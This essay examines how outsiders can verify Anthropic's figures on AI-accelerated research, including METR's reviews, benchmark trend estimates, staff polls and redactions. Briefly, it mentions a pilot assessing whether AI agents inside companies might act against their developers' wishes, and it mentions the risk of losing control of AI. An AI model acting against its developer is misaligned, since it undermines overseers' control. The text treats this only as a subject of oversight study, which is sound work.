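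The best argument that usage shares are harder to manipulate than benchmark scores is that customers have to change their behaviour. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar problems or trying several ways of asking the questions. According to Ryan, Anthropic itself warns that evaluation results can change with details such as the order of multiple-choice options. Raising the share of work that hundreds of thousands of customers delegate is much harder, because many of them are paying and will stop if the results are poor. Some usage records also don't depend on a model's judgement, such as the line counts Anthropic used to check its Claude Code labels.

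The best argument against trusting these figures is that the developer controls almost everything between the customer and the published percentage. It can reword the classifier's instructions, add a product to the sample or count tokens instead of conversations. It can also change what people do by changing a default. If Claude Code stopped asking for permission before each action unless users requested it, measured autonomy could jump immediately with the same model and the same customers. A developer that inflates its score on a public benchmark may get caught, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, but outsiders can't rerun a classifier on private logs.

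On balance, customers' behaviour is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, but the percentage a developer publishes about that behaviour is easier to manipulate. Figures about a developer's own research are even easier to manipulate, because the developer employs the people who produce the records and pays for their tokens.

Comparing several kinds of record would make the figures harder to steer. Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure tracks research automation perfectly, and propose combining measures such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, including computing hardware. If a developer raised its AL4 share from 26% to 40% only by relabelling borderline tasks, the change would not affect how its researchers spent their time or the size of its payroll and computing bills.

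## What outsiders have been able to check

Outsiders have checked AI developers' figures in several ways, and the most thorough checks are the hardest for others to repeat. The table orders four kinds of check by how much the checker can see.

| Kind of check | Example | Problems it can uncover | What the checker takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a summary | News coverage of the 26% figure | Missing denominators, contradictory claims | The records, the labels and the choice of what to publish |
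| Recomputing from released tables | The Economic Index datasets | Results that depend on weighting or grouping | The labels |
| Reviewing an argument with private material | METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report | Miscounts, and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | That the company supplied everything relevant |
| Working inside with data and staff | METR's assessment of August to October 2026 | Rival explanations, and trends in unreleased models | The accuracy of the company's records, and whatever it declines to share |

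### What the released tables allow

The data files Anthropic has released with the Economic Index give percentages for individual O\*NET tasks, so a reader can count feedback loops as augmentation instead of automation, or give every task equal weight, and see how much the headline figure changes. Changes of this kind account for most of the difference between Anthropic's figures and the 78.7% augmentation share that Jadhav and Danve published.

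But recomputation starts from labels that Claude has already assigned. If Claude labelled 80 of 1,000 debugging conversations as feedback loops when the users were really refining the code, the feedback-loop share in the file would be 8 percentage points too high, and reanalysing the file wouldn't reveal the mistake. An outsider would need the transcripts, which Anthropic can't publish without exposing its customers. The files also contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow the same customers from chat to Claude Code.

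Anthropic could let outsiders test the labels without showing them any conversations. A researcher could submit reworded classifier instructions, and Anthropic could run them on an old sample and return only the new percentages. A large change would mean that the published split depends on the wording.

All of this concerns customers. To check claims about research inside Anthropic, outsiders have needed an invitation.

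### METR's review of the February Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey on model use. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report.

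In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Many of its objections concerned the survey. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

One miscounted answer matters more in a small survey. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a survey of 16 staff, which is probably the one METR reviewed. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Without one 700% answer, the mean would be about 115%.

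Coarse questions can hide a trend even in a large sample. If a survey asks only whether the model could replace a junior researcher, everyone may answer "no" while the model goes from doing a tenth of a junior researcher's job to doing half of it. METR recommended more detailed answer options, a bigger sample and different framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning.

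METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The lack of reports is some evidence because customers had been using the model for months, but it would be no evidence if only Anthropic's staff had access.

Anthropic then prepared a revision. METR published its original review together with an updated one covering the changes it expected, and advised readers to use the original. That was sensible, because someone who read only a corrected report would not learn what was wrong with the first one.

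### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment. This time METR examined the pace of research directly, asking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon limit it.

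thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute (the computing power that goes into training), headcount, and historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. METR also saw code output for the whole company and some research teams, spending on AI agents over time, and internal surveys. It held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on measuring acceleration, met its team often and collected data for it.

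The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's conclusions about those models therefore depend on Anthropic's own records of how they scored.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic had published a figure in September, saying that safety received about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D. METR might have been able to confirm or correct that figure.

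METR is largely independent of AI companies. It runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

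The R&D Automation Index does not appear by name in METR's published list. METR's team may well have seen it, since some of the records on the list overlap with the index's raw material and Anthropic redacted the detailed version of the list. But the findings METR puts first concern benchmark scores, training compute, staff reports and bottlenecks, so the assessment is not a check of the claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D. That claim could be wrong even if Anthropic is right that its models are improving twice as fast, and vice versa.

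### Measuring the acceleration

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

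That interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. A model that goes from solving 90% of a test to 95% may have improved a little or a lot, depending on how much harder the last tasks are than the rest. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

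The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would make the acceleration smaller but leave the past year's rate of progress unchanged. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9, but it drops to 1.4 if the earlier rise was really nearly 14 points a year.

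METR's overall judgement is that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their average pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This is the view of most of the people on the project, who disagreed among themselves. It also draws on evidence that isn't public, so rejecting AECI entirely would not refute it.

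METR did not expect this finding. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a uncutnews.ch article that reprints part of the assessment in German, includes its reasoning. Research tends to yield diminishing returns, and progress depends on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would normally require some other input to grow remarkably fast. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had also studied the question, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's surprise makes the finding somewhat more credible, because an assessor who expected a different result is less likely to have looked for confirmation of this one.

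The harder criticism is that something other than AI may explain the steeper trend. Months before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several reasons why Mythos might have come out ahead of trend on coding tasks. The result could be a fluke, since a single model hardly changes the best estimate of a trend. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and might have just caught up. Or it might have spent unusually heavily on training Mythos and be unable to keep raising its spending as quickly.

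METR's evidence weakens some of these explanations more than others. The newer internal models make a fluke less likely because they suggest a lasting change in the trend rather than one lucky jump. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. METR is also confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and it saw the records that would show whether it had. The possibility that Anthropic was catching up is harder to dismiss, because METR lists the company's possibly slow start among the reasons its own estimate could be too high.

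The others are the contribution of things other than AI and the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. In the opposite direction, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or to further automation of research. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects.

The focus on checkable tasks most affects how to interpret the estimate. A news story on NewsBreak describes these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic can train its models more easily on such tasks because it can use the grades as feedback. Its models could therefore be improving twice as fast as before at finding bugs but no faster at choosing which research project to drop. Anthropic's benchmarks also have fewer unsolved tasks left for measuring the next models.

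### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure is not public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but was not on this project and has not read the full version. The public reasoning is partly an argument by elimination, which rules out training compute as an explanation and leaves AI as the obvious candidate.

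Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, according to Brinsa. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

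Researchers also told METR in interviews that AI mainly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though they saw early signs that it might soon. This is compatible with the R&D Automation Index, where none of the August work reached AL5.

METR looked at algorithms, data, and computing power for training and for experiments, and found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Lorica (2026) goes through these limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers the central finding significant. The doubling deserves much more weight than the forecast.

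### Why staff polls count for little

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and reported a twelvefold productivity gain with their best internal model. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

An emoji poll is weak evidence, even compared with other surveys. People choose whether to respond, and those who like the model most may be more likely to do so. Colleagues can usually see who picked which emoji, so sceptics have to vote publicly. Respondents also don't have to specify whether "12 times" refers to all of last week's work or only the parts where the model helped most.

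Staff had reported about half as much uplift a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The newer model may be that much better, but staff who remembered the earlier poll may also have given higher estimates because they expected a newer model to help more.

METR has good reason to distrust self-reports of speed, since the developers in its 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. Such reports also don't measure the value of the work. In METR's survey published in May 2026, the median self-reported change was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of people's work.

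Repeating the trial with newer tools would be better than another poll. METR began such an experiment in August 2025, with more developers and the latest AI tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data gave an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the remaining sample would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. It also could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer was running several agents at once.

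All of these problems would probably be worse at Anthropic, where hardly anyone would agree to spend a month without Claude. Redwood Research proposes that a third party survey or interview AI companies' staff, managers and leaders, preferably with the same questions at every company. It would prefer employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean. Such a survey or interview would fix the vague question and the public voting, but people would still have to guess how their work would have gone without AI.

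Cotra finds the polls more credible. She estimates that AI would have to increase researchers' labour about tenfold to double overall progress after several months of faster research, and she notes that staff report an increase of about twelvefold. Her estimate starts from METR's doubling and adds assumptions about how much labour matters, so the match is at most weak support for both numbers. She also considers much higher or lower values plausible.

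### The August Risk Report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August, two days after METR began work. An early commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. In the public version of the report, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said AI had produced a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

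METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

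METR is right about this. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. Anthropic's sentence accurately reflected its central estimate, but it reduced a number with wide uncertainty to a statement that the company had not reached a threshold.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the autumn assessment, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which has consequences under the company's own policy.

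Cotra believes that Anthropic has met the threshold in the policy that took effect in July. She describes two conditions for meeting it: Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and AI automation plausibly explains the faster progress. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

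Who is right could depend on the baseline. METR compares the present pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an earlier sustained rate 20% above that average, METR's doubling would be only about a 1.7-fold acceleration under the policy. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. On the other hand, Anthropic only has to "expect" a doubling to meet the threshold, and METR's central estimate is already a doubling.

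The August report and METR also define acceleration differently. The report, as Benzinga described its claim, compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compares this year with earlier years. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the pace is twice what it was before but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. So "about double" and "not yet by a factor of 2" could both be true of the same company in the same month.

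Anthropic also published estimates in the system cards for two of its models. thezvi reports that the Claude Opus 5.5 card, released about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at a minimum of 1.5 times. The estimate of about 1.7 comes from the Haiku 5.5 card. The Opus figure is a minimum, so it could reflect the same pace as the other estimates, and both Anthropic figures lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

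According to ETV Bharat, the report Sam McCandlish has promised on Anthropic's pace will also cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report would be most useful if Anthropic stated which baseline it used and gave a range for the acceleration, as well as saying whether it has reached the policy's threshold.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on the removed evidence.

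METR complained openly that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this important. It says that even with full access, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so another competent team might have read the same 100 pages and settled on 1.5.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details could help other companies go faster. That is also an argument about safety, since faster rivals would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off, but he is still weighing it, according to ETV Bharat.

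His argument is convincing for a description of a new training method, but less so for a single number such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. A rival would learn from that number that fast progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. Some numbers fall in between, such as a breakdown of which stage of training had improved most. It would help a rival decide where to put its researchers, but it would also help the public judge whether AI caused the improvement.

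Companies can give METR access without making redactions on this scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered whether agents might act against their developer's wishes, a subject on which there are probably fewer commercial secrets to protect. The pilot also suggests that several companies could undergo a common assessment of acceleration, which would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

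### Common measures, embedded evaluators and the law

Chan and colleagues' proposed metrics, from the research organisation GovAI, would make it easier to compare companies. METR received data on two of them, headcount and part of the spending on capital. Its published list does not mention records of how researchers divide their hours, which would have helped test the 80% estimate by showing which parts of the work AI had shortened.

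METR has also proposed questions about the acceleration of AI R&D that it believes the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. It published them in October 2026, separately from its assessment, and used them to organise its conclusions about Anthropic, according to uncutnews.ch. A fixed set of questions makes omissions easier to spot, for example if a company answers a question about bottlenecks one year and leaves it blank the next.

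An eleven-week visit can't establish whether the trend continues, but the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could follow it for longer. In early November, McCandlish still described them as a commitment. He said that METR's assessment was separate and had begun well before, but called it "a good illustration" of why such evaluators are a good idea, NDTV reported.

Embedded evaluators could check the index in ways that METR's assessment apparently did not. They could watch a researcher work through a task, rate the task themselves, and compare their rating with Claude's. They could also notice when Anthropic changes the rating model or its instructions. Whether the public learns of any problems depends on the terms of the evaluators' access. If Anthropic keeps the right to redact anything, the evaluators may find that the 26% should have been 15% but be unable to publish the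 evidence.

An evaluator that works by invitation has to consider the risk of losing access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges that being willing to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's public complaint suggests that this risk did not silence it. A newer or smaller organisation might be more cautious, especially if most of its work depended on one company.

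No law required Anthropic to give METR access or to publish the evidence it redacted, and the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Securities law does require a company that wants to sell shares to the US public to file a description of its material risks, and Anthropic stated in such a filing that it may imminently meet its acceleration threshold. But the filing doesn't have to include training records or the information needed to recalculate the pace.

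thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks that legislators should want to see METR's full report. A committee could read the 100 pages in confidence, which would answer much of McCandlish's worry about rivals. It would probably need its own technical staff to judge them, since METR's team had eleven weeks and the help of Anthropic's researchers and still disagreed about what the evidence meant.
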